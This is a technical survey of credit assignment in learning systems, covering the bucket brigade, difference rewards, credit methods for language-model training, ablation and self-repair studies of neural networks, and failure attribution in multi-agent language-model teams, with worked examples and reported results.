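John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designed a system in which rules pass credit to one another, with no central record of what each rule did. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), Holland explains that each rule has a condition, an action and a message that it posts when it acts. One rule's message can satisfy another rule's condition, so rules can form chains.

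Every rule has a number called its strength. When a rule's conditions hold, it bids a fraction of its strength, and the fraction is larger for more specific conditions. The highest bidders act. Each rule that acts transfers the amount it bid from its own strength to the rules whose messages enabled it. When a reward arrives from outside, the rules active at that moment share it.

For example, in a chain of three rules, A enables B, B enables C, and C's action earns 50 points. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. On the first run, A's bid of 10 points leaves the system because no other rule enabled A. B's bid goes to A, C's bid goes to B, and C receives the 50 points.

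| Runs completed | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 50 | 455 | 486 | 498 |

Credit moves back one link per run, so a rule n steps before the reward receives credit only after about n runs. To shorten this delay in long plans, Holland suggested using a general rule, such as "going home", that can stay active from the start of the journey to the end. This rule receives the final reward and, on the next run, passes some of it to the rule that began the plan.

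All three strengths approach 500, where each rule pays out 50 points and takes in 50. Grefenstette (1988) proved in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that the rules in any chain have equal strengths once payments balance this way. The strengths are meant for choosing between rival rules. They add up to more in a longer chain, so they are not shares of the reward, but the total doesn't matter for that choice.

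### Parasitic rules

The bucket brigade rewards a rule for enabling a successful rule, whether or not it helped. If a useless rule, P, posts the same message as B whenever B acts, C splits the 50 points it passes back between them. B and P each receive 25, so both settle at a strength of 250, even though only B is necessary. B can now lose to a rival that has a strength of 300 but leads to a smaller reward.

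Holland argued that parasites usually fail. C also requires the environment to be in a certain state, and if P acts without B, nothing has produced that state. P then gives up its bid and gets nothing back. Holland mentioned the case where P and B act together, as in the example above, but left it aside.

Grefenstette found another way for a misleading rule to gain strength. In his example, rule R6 earned 1,000 points in one situation and nothing in another. Rule R4 led to the situation where R6 earned nothing, while the competing rule R5 led to a reward of 300. He compared the bucket brigade with "profit sharing", in which every rule that acted during a run receives the same final reward. The table shows the rules' strengths after 1,000 runs.

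| Rule | Reward that follows | Strength with bucket brigade | Strength with profit sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0 | 644 | 4 |
| R5 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| R6 | 1,000 or 0 | 531 | 999 |

R6 was passing R4 credit it had gained elsewhere, so the system kept choosing R4 over R5. The system averaged 526 points per run out of a possible 650 with the bucket brigade, and 628 with profit sharing. Profit sharing, the cruder method, did better because its credit came directly from the final result. But it requires someone to decide where each run begins and ends, and Grefenstette thought it might not suit systems in which many rules act at once.

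### Scoring whole rule sets

According to Demski, the difficulty of assigning credit to single rules split the field. Holland's approach became known as the Michigan style. The rival Pittsburgh style scored complete sets of rules, so a set survived or disappeared as a whole. Smith's program LS-1, an early example, learned to play poker. It copied the sets that did well and made new ones by exchanging blocks of rules between them. Like natural selection, this can favour good rules without scoring them individually.

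Grefenstette compared the approaches on a task with 288 positions. Each run involved eight decisions and ended in a reward between 0 and 1,000. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 250 |
| Bucket brigade | 468 |
| Profit sharing | 632 |
| Whole rule sets (LS-1) | 724 |
| Whole rule sets, with profit sharing to choose between rules | 791 |
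| The same, with the bucket brigade to group rules | 943 |

The last system, RUDI, used the bucket brigade's tendency to give linked rules similar strengths. It sorted each set's rules by strength before exchanging blocks of them, so rules from the same chain tended to stay together. The strengths were useful for identifying rules that worked together, even though they were a poor measure of each rule's value. Grefenstette cautioned that the results for the two simple systems depended on many settings that nobody yet knew how to tune.

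Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, tried to repair the market with the Hayek Machine, in which agents compete to act and each has an incentive to improve the performance of the whole system. In an earlier version, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, an agent's price came to estimate the future reward from using it, and a new agent could enter only if its expected reward was higher than that of its direct competitors. The Hayek Machine learned to solve harder block-stacking puzzles than any earlier learning program had, but it needed rewards for intermediate steps to solve them in general.

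### Backpropagation

Neural networks now mostly learn by backpropagation, which Demski calls essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Both pass a signal back along a chain, but backpropagation calculates the signal from the system's equations.

Suppose part A produces a number, B triples it and C doubles the result to give the score. Raising C's input by 1 raises the score by 2. Raising B's input by 1 raises C's input by 3, which raises the score by 3 × 2 = 6. Each part multiplies the slope it receives from the next part by its own slope and passes the product back. If a part feeds several others, it adds up the slopes they send back. A part whose output makes no difference to the parts it feeds gets a slope of zero, however valuable those parts are, so it can't get credit for their contribution as R4 did for R6's.

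A single backward pass through a network gives the slope for every weight and takes only a few times as much computation as a forward pass. This is why gradient descent was so much faster than random perturbation in the comparison by Werfel and colleagues.

The method fails if any link between a part and the score lacks a usable equation. Minsky pointed out that someone maximizing the output of a black box can't use differentiation and has to explore by trial. A football result has no known slope with respect to a player's decisions, and neither does a right-or-wrong mark with respect to the words in an answer. Language-model training therefore uses backpropagation only after a rule related to REINFORCE has determined from the mark which words to make more or less likely. Backpropagation can't add information about which words were responsible for the mark.

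Even when the equations are available, the slope for a variable doesn't measure its share of the success. If a system's score is x times y, the slope for each variable is the value of the other.

| x | y | Score | Slope for x | Slope for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, raising x by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.4. The slopes add up to 7, although the score is 12 and setting either part to zero would lose all 12 points. In the second row, x has contributed nothing, but it has the larger slope because raising it would increase the score most. In the third row, neither part gets a signal, although raising both to 1 would raise the score to 1. Slopes are useful for deciding what to change next, as long as the change is small.

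### Difference rewards

If a designer has no equations for the parts but can work out what the score would be without each one, difference rewards are an option. Agogino and Tumer write the reward for part i as

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i),

where z is what all the parts did and G is the system score. This is the leave-one-out score, used as a reward during learning.

The second term doesn't depend on what part i does. So if part i changes its behaviour while the other parts stay the same, and D_i rises by 5, the system score must also have risen by 5, which means a part can't raise its own reward through a change that lowers the system score.

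The global reward has this property too, but the subtraction also removes much of the noise. In an additive system, the contributions of the other parts appear in both terms and cancel completely. In the earlier example with 101 equal parts, a part needed about 400 trials to detect its effect from the global reward, but could learn it from one trial with a difference reward.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested this in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* with 168 simulated agents. Each week, every agent chose one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x agents scored x × e^(−x/6), which is highest when x is six, and the system score was the total for the week. Spreading the agents evenly, with 24 a night, scores about 3.1, while putting six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh scores about 13.2.

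The researchers compared three rewards, averaging each over 50 runs. The agents reached the best possible score with both the difference reward and the global reward, but with the global reward they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. When only one night of the week counted towards the score, they took 1,250 weeks with the global reward, more than four times as long as with the difference reward.

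The third reward divided each night's score equally among the people who came that night. Agents given this reward did badly and got worse as they learned. Someone in the crowd of 132 gets almost nothing under this rule but would get 0.31 by joining six people on a quiet night, so the crowd spreads out and lowers the scores of the other nights. Under the difference reward, the same person gets roughly zero in the crowd and −0.03 on the quiet night, because a seventh person slightly lowers that night's score.

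In another simulation, from *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the difference reward also beat the global reward, and by a wider margin with four drones than with two. The margin should grow with the number of drones if the difference reward helps mainly by removing the noise from other parts.

### How difference rewards go wrong

The guarantee holds only if the other parts stay the same. Wolpert and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by giving some "leader" agents two followers each, who always went to the bar on the same night as their leader. The formula removed a leader but left the followers where they were, so it compared the real week with one that could never happen. When the scores were chosen to exploit this, agents pursuing their difference rewards lowered the system score. The researchers then had the program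 look for agents whose choices were correlated and treat each group of three as a single part. Performance quickly rose to the best possible level.

A part may also know too little to calculate its reward. Agogino and Tumer discuss a version of the reward that leaves out whatever the part can't observe, and warn that a part can then raise its own reward while lowering the system score. In the bar, an agent who sees only three of the ten people there would calculate that joining them adds 0.23 to the score, when it would actually lower the score by 0.13.

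Redundancy causes a different problem. If either of two parts is enough for a score of 1 and both work, each gets zero, as with the leave-one-out score, so neither is rewarded for continuing to work. If one stops, the other's reward for working rises to 1, so the signal helps preserve the last working part but not the backup. If both happen to stop at once, the system fails before the reward for working has risen for either. A designer who wants a backup has to include breakdowns in the trials so that the backup sometimes raises the score.

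*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a difference reward to train pairs of language models on mathematics. One model, the Thinker, wrote out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, used it to answer the question. The Thinker's reward was based on the pair's result minus the Solver's result when working alone, so a Thinker that added nothing got no credit. The researchers couldn't do the same for the Solver, because without it there was no answer to score, so they rewarded it with a mixture of the pair's result and its own result alone.

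In their main comparison, on 500 problems, four models trained this way scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than the same models trained with a shared reward. That is only 5 to 11 more problems solved, though all four models did better with the difference reward. Results on smaller tests varied widely. On one set of competition problems, one model rose from 25% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. The difference reward also required extra runs of the Solver, and the researchers didn't give the shared-reward training the same amount of computing.

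### When the rewards must add up

When people work in a team, their rewards often have to come out of what the team earns. In his 1982 article *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams where only the joint output is visible. He proved that, under standard assumptions about effort, no rule that always divides exactly that output can give every member a reason to work the efficient amount.

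For example, suppose two partners each bring in 12 pounds for every hour they work. Work is tiring, and for each partner the cost of working h hours is equivalent to h² pounds, so five hours cost 25 and six cost 36. It is efficient for each to work six hours, because the sixth hour costs 11 pounds and a seventh would cost 13. Together they then take in 144 pounds at a cost of 72, which leaves a gain of 72.

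If they split the takings equally, each keeps only 6 of the 12 pounds from an extra hour. The third hour costs 5 and the fourth costs 7, so both stop after three. The takings fall to 72 pounds and the cost to 18, leaving a gain of 54.

No rule that divides the takings exactly can fix this. A partner who works five hours instead of six saves 11 pounds' worth of effort, and the takings fall from 144 pounds to 132. To discourage this, the rule has to pay that partner at least 11 pounds less when the takings are 132. But the takings don't show which partner worked less, so the rule has to pay each of them at least 11 pounds less, or at least 22 in all. If it divides the takings exactly, it can reduce their total pay by only the 12 pounds that the takings fell.

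One solution is to let an outsider keep some of the money. An owner could pay each partner 72 pounds if the takings reach 144 and nothing if they fall short. Neither partner would then gain by slacking while the other worked six hours, but neither would gain by working if the other did nothing. Another solution is to measure each person's hours and pay 12 pounds for each, which uses up the takings exactly because the partners' contributions are additive. In the workshop, where contributions interact, paying the carpenter and the painter their difference rewards would cost more than the two bring in.

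The theorem matters less for software. A reward in a learning program is only a number, so every part can receive the whole system's score without anyone having to pay for it. The remaining difficulty is noise, which recent work on language models tries to reduce.

### Separate rewards within one answer

Sometimes the system score is a sum of scores that can be checked separately. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorCredit*, trained a language model to write out its reasoning about a product's pictures and description, then state the product's packaged weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. GRPO adds up the scores for the three answers and gives every word the same credit. If the weight and dimensions are badly wrong, training discourages the reasoning about folding even when it was right.

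AnchorCredit gives each stated answer credit for its own score. To decide which reasoning sentences should also get that credit, it uses the model's attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes a new one. If the model attended to a sentence much more while writing the weight than while writing the other answers, the sentence gets the credit for the weight. If the attention doesn't clearly favour any answer, the sentence gets the shared credit.

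| Training | Error in weight | Error in dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward (GRPO) | 30.86% | 22.48% |
| Separate credit for the stated answers only | 30.80% | 21.88% |
| Separate credit for the reasoning only | 25.27% | 19.90% |
| Separate credit for both (AnchorCredit) | 25.12% | 19.68% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the reasoning, where the method has to guess which answer each sentence belongs to. Its guesses seem reasonable. When it picked a main answer for a sentence, its choice matched another language model's label 92% of the time, although keyword matching did almost as well, at 90%. But agreement about a sentence's topic doesn't prove that the sentence affected the answer.

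The gain in the table is probably larger than is typical, because the table compares only one trained model of each kind. When the researchers trained three of each, the average error in weight fell from 28.35% to 26.10%. Another method, GDPO, reached 26.23% while still giving the whole response one signal. GDPO puts the separate scores on a common scale before adding them, and AnchorCredit does similar rescaling, so some of AnchorCredit's gain may come from that. But GDPO did worse than GRPO at estimating the nutrients in photographs of food, and AnchorCredit did better than both.

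### Different rewards for planning and execution

Most long tasks don't come with a separate check for each part. *SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching for information, and scored only the final answer. A single model plays two roles: the planner hands out subtasks and decides when to stop, and the executor carries out each subtask with search tools and reports back.

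The researchers found that in about 26% of subtasks, the subtask's result did not match the final result, for example when the executor found the right fact but the agent still gave a wrong answer. They therefore gave the planner full credit or blame for the final answer, while the executor shares the credit for a success but not the blame for a failure. The executor also gets word-by-word feedback from a stronger "teacher" model.

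The planner gets a further signal from comparing attempts at the same question. Suppose eight attempts begin with the same subtask and the same report. Four then look up a person, and three of them succeed. The other four look up a place, and only one succeeds. Looking up the person gets extra credit because it did better than the average for that situation. This resembles a difference reward, but it compares actual attempts instead of imagining one without the part. It requires several attempts that reach the same point and then diverge, and only about 24% of the planning decisions could be compared this way.

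SCAD averaged 46.1% correct answers across 11 sets of questions, compared with 41.6% for the best competing method. The researchers also added its components one at a time.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shared final reward, with separate planning and execution | 39.9% |
| Adding the teacher's feedback on execution | 43.8% |
| Adding the comparison of planning decisions | 45.0% |
| Removing blame for failures from execution | 46.1% |

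Well over half of the improvement came from the teacher, which adds knowledge that the final mark doesn't contain. The two changes to how the final mark was used added a little over one point each. Either gain could be partly chance, since each version was run three times and results typically varied by about a point between runs. One check supports the planning comparison. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points over a version with no comparison, while making the planner's ordinary signal 1.6 times as strong, without comparing decisions, raised it by only 0.3.

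## Does attribution find the right parts in systems that can be checked?

Nobody has a complete account of how a cell or a large neural network works, so it is usually hard to tell whether an attribution method has credited the right parts. Some researchers therefore test the method on a machine whose workings engineers know. Others use the scores to predict what a new intervention will do, then carry out the intervention to check the prediction.

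### Lesions in a microprocessor

The MOS 6502 is a 1970s microprocessor that ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's home video games. Engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors to whole programs. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the chip the way neuroscientists study a brain.

One of their experiments copied a lesion study, in which researchers look at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. They forced each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn to stay on. Each time, they tried to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and counted a game as lost if the system never drew its first frame.

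| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the second row appear specialized. A researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use.

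A transistor can still matter to only one game, because a fault does harm only if the program triggers it. Suppose a stuck transistor stops an adder from carrying a 1 out of the fourth binary digit. The adder still gets 7 + 8 = 15 right, since that sum doesn't need the carry, but it gets 8 + 8 wrong. A game that adds 8 and 8 while starting up may crash, while a game that adds only smaller numbers will start normally. The game is part of the transistor's background, and testing a fourth game could sort the transistors differently.

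In defence of lesion studies, the table correctly shows whether a game will start with a given transistor stuck on, which is what someone repairing the chip for that game would want to know. The mistake is treating "this game needs it" as a description of what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording say the lesions would have been far more meaningful if they could have controlled the exact code the processor was running. With the faulty adder, an experimenter could run thousands of sums and find that only those needing one particular carry came out wrong, which would nearly reveal what the transistor does.

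They also accept that lesions to single neurons can have marked effects in simple animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*, and that disabling the whole graphics chip might roughly separate some functions. But they don't think locating a function is the same as understanding it.

Their experiment was also limited because it disabled only one transistor at a time, so it gives no reason to think the processor could do without any two of the 1,565 harmless transistors at once. Kording later worked on a method that disables parts in combination, and tests on neural networks show why disabling parts together matters.

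### When other parts compensate

Language models contain attention heads, units that carry information from one word to another. Researchers can estimate what any head contributes by disabling it and running the model again, a method called ablation. The estimate can be wrong because other parts of the model may change what they do when the head is disabled.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increased and made up for part of the loss. This was surprising, because a model never has layers knocked out in normal use. It also made credit hard to assign, since some could go to both the original layer and the one that compensated for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation for single heads in several models.

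The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Its margin is the right name's score minus the wrong name's score. Three heads called name movers do much of the copying of the right name to the output, so we might expect the margin to fall sharply without them.

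Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that disabling all three name mover heads changes the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads that compensate for the loss. Disabling the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of disabling each head, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already disabled. They ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for random ranking.

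Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single heads in the intact model, however precise, cannot always distinguish a completely idle backup from a useless head, just as either copy of a duplicated gene can look useless while the other works. When the researchers disabled other trios of heads, causing a similar amount of harm, the ranking did no better than chance at finding the name movers' backups. The method therefore depends on an analyst who already knows which main parts to remove.

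### Heads that help or harm depending on the others

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the same model with a gentler form of ablation, replacing a head's output with its output for a similar sentence containing three different names. The table shows how far the margin fell, averaged over 1,000 pairs of sentences. The "circuit" is the set of 26 heads that earlier researchers identified as doing this task.

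| | Other 118 heads working | Other 118 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit working | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | 4.75 | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. The other 118 heads raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is working, but without the circuit they lower it by about 1.1, pushing the model towards the wrong name. This is the same kind of reversal as sign epistasis between mutations.

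A single head's score also depends heavily on whether the rest of the model is running normally. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two common tests. One ablates a head in an otherwise normal run, which resembles a leave-one-out score. The other runs the model on the altered sentence and restores one head's normal output, which resembles an added-first score. The most important name mover scored 2.58 on the second test but 0.29 on the first, because other heads can compensate for its loss in a normal run.

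Heads that detect the repeated name had the opposite problem. Restoring one of them alone had almost no effect, because the later heads that use its information weren't working normally. The removal test ranked all nine heads in this earlier stage among the top 26, while the restoration test left out eight of them. A researcher who used either test alone would have missed part of the circuit.

### Backups or counterweights?

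Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair comes from parts that always cancel some of what the main part adds, rather than from spare parts that switch on when the main part fails. Suppose a main part adds 10 to the score, and a second part always subtracts 30% of whatever the main part adds. The score is normally 10 − 3 = 7. Removing the main part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The 3-point difference looks like repair, even though the second part is following the same rule as before.

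Ahmad and colleagues tested whether other units back up the main signal or offset it, using four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the answer. The researchers changed this signal gradually from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of other units at each setting. A backup unit would stay idle until the signal had fallen far enough and then switch on, while the contribution of an offsetting unit would change linearly with the signal.

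Of the 81 testable units, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings to within about 9% of each unit's range. This is good evidence for counterweights in this task, but the study tested only one task in these four models and selected units with a recognisable link to words for truth or falsehood.

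Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of the eight supposed backup heads in GPT-2 acted more like a counterweight, lowering the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and raising it by 0.24 once the name movers were disabled. Another acted more like a backup, with its contribution rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Three others had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working.

Other parts of a system don't always compensate when one is removed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for backups to the circuits that four models use to tell living things from objects. After the researchers removed each main circuit, the same search method found no strong, compact replacement, though it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many parts.

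### Predicting the removal of many parts

If parts can compensate for one another in these ways, adding up single-part scores should give poor predictions when many parts are removed at once. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) measured how poor these predictions are.

One of their networks sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using 22,720 filters, small units that each detect a pattern. To apply their method, COAR, they disabled a random 5% of the filters, recorded how strongly the network still favoured the right category for a given photograph, and repeated this 100,000 times with different filters. They then used regression to give each filter a score, so that the working filters' scores added up as closely as possible to the recorded results.

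On new random sets of filters, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual results, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out scores, the best of the rival methods. Squaring these correlations gives the approximate share of the variance each method explains, about 42% and 12%. COAR has an advantage because it measures a filter's average effect when about 5% of the others are missing, as in the test, while leave-one-out measures the effect when no others are missing.

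If the network had been additive, 100,000 exact scores would have been more than enough to determine all the effects, and the correlation would have been 1. It was lower because of interactions, including the noise they add to the estimates. Accuracy declined only gradually as the removals became larger. In a smaller network, scores fitted with 10% of filters missing had a correlation of 0.74 with the results of new removals of that size, and 0.68 when 15% were missing.

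The scores were more useful than one might expect from these correlations. Shah and colleagues used them to choose filters whose removal should change one behaviour without affecting the others, then removed those filters.

| Aim of the edit | Filters removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the network forget the category "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% |
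| Stop a planted blue square from causing errors | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% |
| Improve the worst-served group of bird photographs | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| Improve the worst-served group of faces | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |

The last edit lowered the network's overall accuracy by 5%, but the others had little effect on overall performance. Modest correlations can be enough to choose a few filters that strongly affect one behaviour, because this is easier than predicting the result of every random removal.

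Later work has tried to capture the interactions that the additive model leaves out. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) disabled random sets of attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter language model and fitted a model that could include interactions between heads. It then used the fitted model to choose which heads to remove while keeping the language model's accuracy on history questions as high as possible. These choices kept accuracy higher than an additive model's choices did in early, middle and late layers. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, also accounted for much more of the variation in the late layers.

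*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports scores for all 32 combinations of five optional components in a language-model agent that answers questions. In predicting each combination's score from the other 31, an additive model explained 87% of the variance, while a model with pairwise interactions explained 75%. The pairwise model probably fitted some noise, because it had to estimate 16 numbers from only 31 scores. Additive scores were therefore the better practical guide for this agent, though small interactions could still exist.

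Scores for single parts can also predict well how much damage removing one part will do. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) calculates how strongly each part of a language model influences later parts, without disabling anything. The researchers then cut 156 of the connections between parts, one at a time. Within each layer, the ranking by calculated influence closely matched the ranking by damage from the cuts, with correlations of 0.86 for influence on attention heads and 0.90 for influence on the model's other main type of unit. The damage varied more than ten-thousandfold, which makes ranking easier, and cutting one connection at a time doesn't show which parts could replace each other.

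Two recent papers focus on the missing interactions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes reporting the share of the variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained, then the share still unexplained after including pairs. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that even pairs may not be enough for networks that classify sprays of particles. A diagram of pairwise links looks the same whether three measurements are strongly linked because they all vary together or because of three unrelated pairwise effects.

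### Shapley values for neural units

Kording later co-authored another lesion study, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025). This time the researchers disabled units in many combinations and calculated their Shapley values.

Their largest test used Mixtral, a language model with 56 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers has eight sub-networks called "experts", and the model uses two of the eight for each word or piece of a word. The researchers used Shapley values to measure how much each of the 256 experts contributed to nine simple tasks, including arithmetic, naming capital cities and recognising languages. Estimating these values from 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

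The arithmetic scores were checked by removing experts and testing the model on a different task, school mathematics problems on which it normally scored about 65%.

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring one | Slight rise |
| The lowest-scoring five | Fell by 4% on average |
| The lowest-scoring 70 | Fell by 14% |
| The highest-scoring one | About the same fall as for the lowest 70 |
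| The highest-scoring 40 | Fell to zero |

The ranking clearly separated experts the model needed from those it could largely do without, and it held on problems that Dixit and colleagues hadn't used to calculate it. But telling the top experts from the bottom ones is much easier than predicting the damage from removing any chosen group. Removing the most important expert alone did so much harm that a simple leave-one-out test would also have identified it. The experiment therefore supports the scores but doesn't show that Shapley values were necessary to get them.

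One experiment removed neurons from networks of 200 neurons that recognise handwritten digits. When training had penalised large weights, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 left accuracy unchanged. Without the penalty, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy only to 50%, because more of the neurons contributed to recognising the digits.

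A network that generates faces compensated more visibly. When researchers removed the units that produced teeth, it generated people smiling with closed lips. Someone who judged only whether these faces looked realistic might have concluded that the teeth units did nothing. When the researchers also removed the units for eyes, the network left a dark shape around the eyes.

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions can't show whether two neurons overlap or depend on each other, and they leave analyzing interactions for later work. They also say, much as Jonas and Kording did, that the method identifies what each unit contributes but not how.

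### Which agent caused the failure?

Companies and researchers now combine language-model agents into teams, in which one agent might plan a task, another search the web and a third check the answer. When a team fails, whoever maintains it wants to know where the error occurred, but the log may contain dozens of messages.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks. Human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and a method has to identify both from the log. The paper reported that the best method found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Those figures come from older language models, so they serve as a historical baseline.

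*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step because an agent usually speaks several times. A method can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In a log of 40 steps split equally among four agents, a random guess would find the right agent one time in four and the right step one time in 40.

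Researchers have since developed methods specifically for this task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one, AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with the faulty steps marked. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces another benchmark, which also accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the marked one. This suits an engineer who will read the surrounding messages anyway, but it makes scores harder to compare with those from the stricter test.

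### When a failure has several causes

The correct answers depend on how a decisive error is defined. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a counterfactual definition, in which an error is decisive if the team would have succeeded after someone corrected the action at that step and let the team carry on from there. Several steps may pass this test, and the benchmark's rule is to blame the earliest.

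Suppose a researcher agent reports the wrong date and a checker agent approves it. Correcting either action would have made the answer correct, so both were decisive, but the rule blames only the researcher. The team's owner might do better to improve the checker, which could catch other mistakes too.

If the researcher reports the wrong population for a city and a calculator agent divides that figure by the wrong area, correcting only one mistake still leaves the answer wrong.

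| Type of failure | Result of correcting one error | Decisive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Needed both errors | The team succeeds | Both |
| Either error was enough | The team still fails | Neither |

Under the counterfactual test, nobody is responsible for the failure in the second row, even though it contained two obvious mistakes. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* instead defines the responsible step as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. That definition would pick out the researcher, although correcting the researcher's step alone wouldn't have prevented the failure. A method could therefore explain a failure usefully and still be wrong according to one of the answer keys.

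*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds to this ambiguity with MP-Bench, a set of 289 logs that several experts assessed separately. It keeps their different answers and reasons and scores a method on both, which is fairer when more than one answer is reasonable. But agreement with experts doesn't prove that correcting a step would have made the task succeed.

### Comparing the tests

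The three kinds of test check scores against different standards: the chip's design, the result of a further ablation and the judgement of human experts. A score can therefore pass one test and fail another. The microprocessor's lesion scores would perfectly predict the results of repeating the same lesions, because the simulation gives the same result every time, but they were a poor guide to what the transistors do. Shah and colleagues used their scores to remove the network's ability to recognise chain-link fences without knowing what any of the eight filters computed.

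Predictions were best when the new intervention resembled the ones used to compute the scores, as with random sets of filters of about the same size. They failed badly for the name movers, where the researchers deliberately removed several heads that do the same job. Random removal seldom tests such combinations. If 5% of parts are missing, both parts of a given pair are missing in only about one run in 400, so a strong interaction between them barely affects the average accuracy. An engineer planning to remove a whole group of similar parts should test that group directly.

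Systems with known workings can also be unusually easy tests. Some researchers test attribution methods on small networks built by translating a program into weights, so they know exactly what each part does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these networks, and 99 had no measurable interaction of the kind they were studying. A method that ignores interactions could do well on most of these networks and still fail on GPT-2.

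For agent teams, the counterfactual definition provides a better check than an expert's opinion. An engineer could correct the marked step, run the rest of the task many times, and compare the success rate with that of runs restarted from the same point without the correction. The uncorrected runs are necessary because language models' outputs vary, so a team that failed once may succeed on a second attempt even without the correction.
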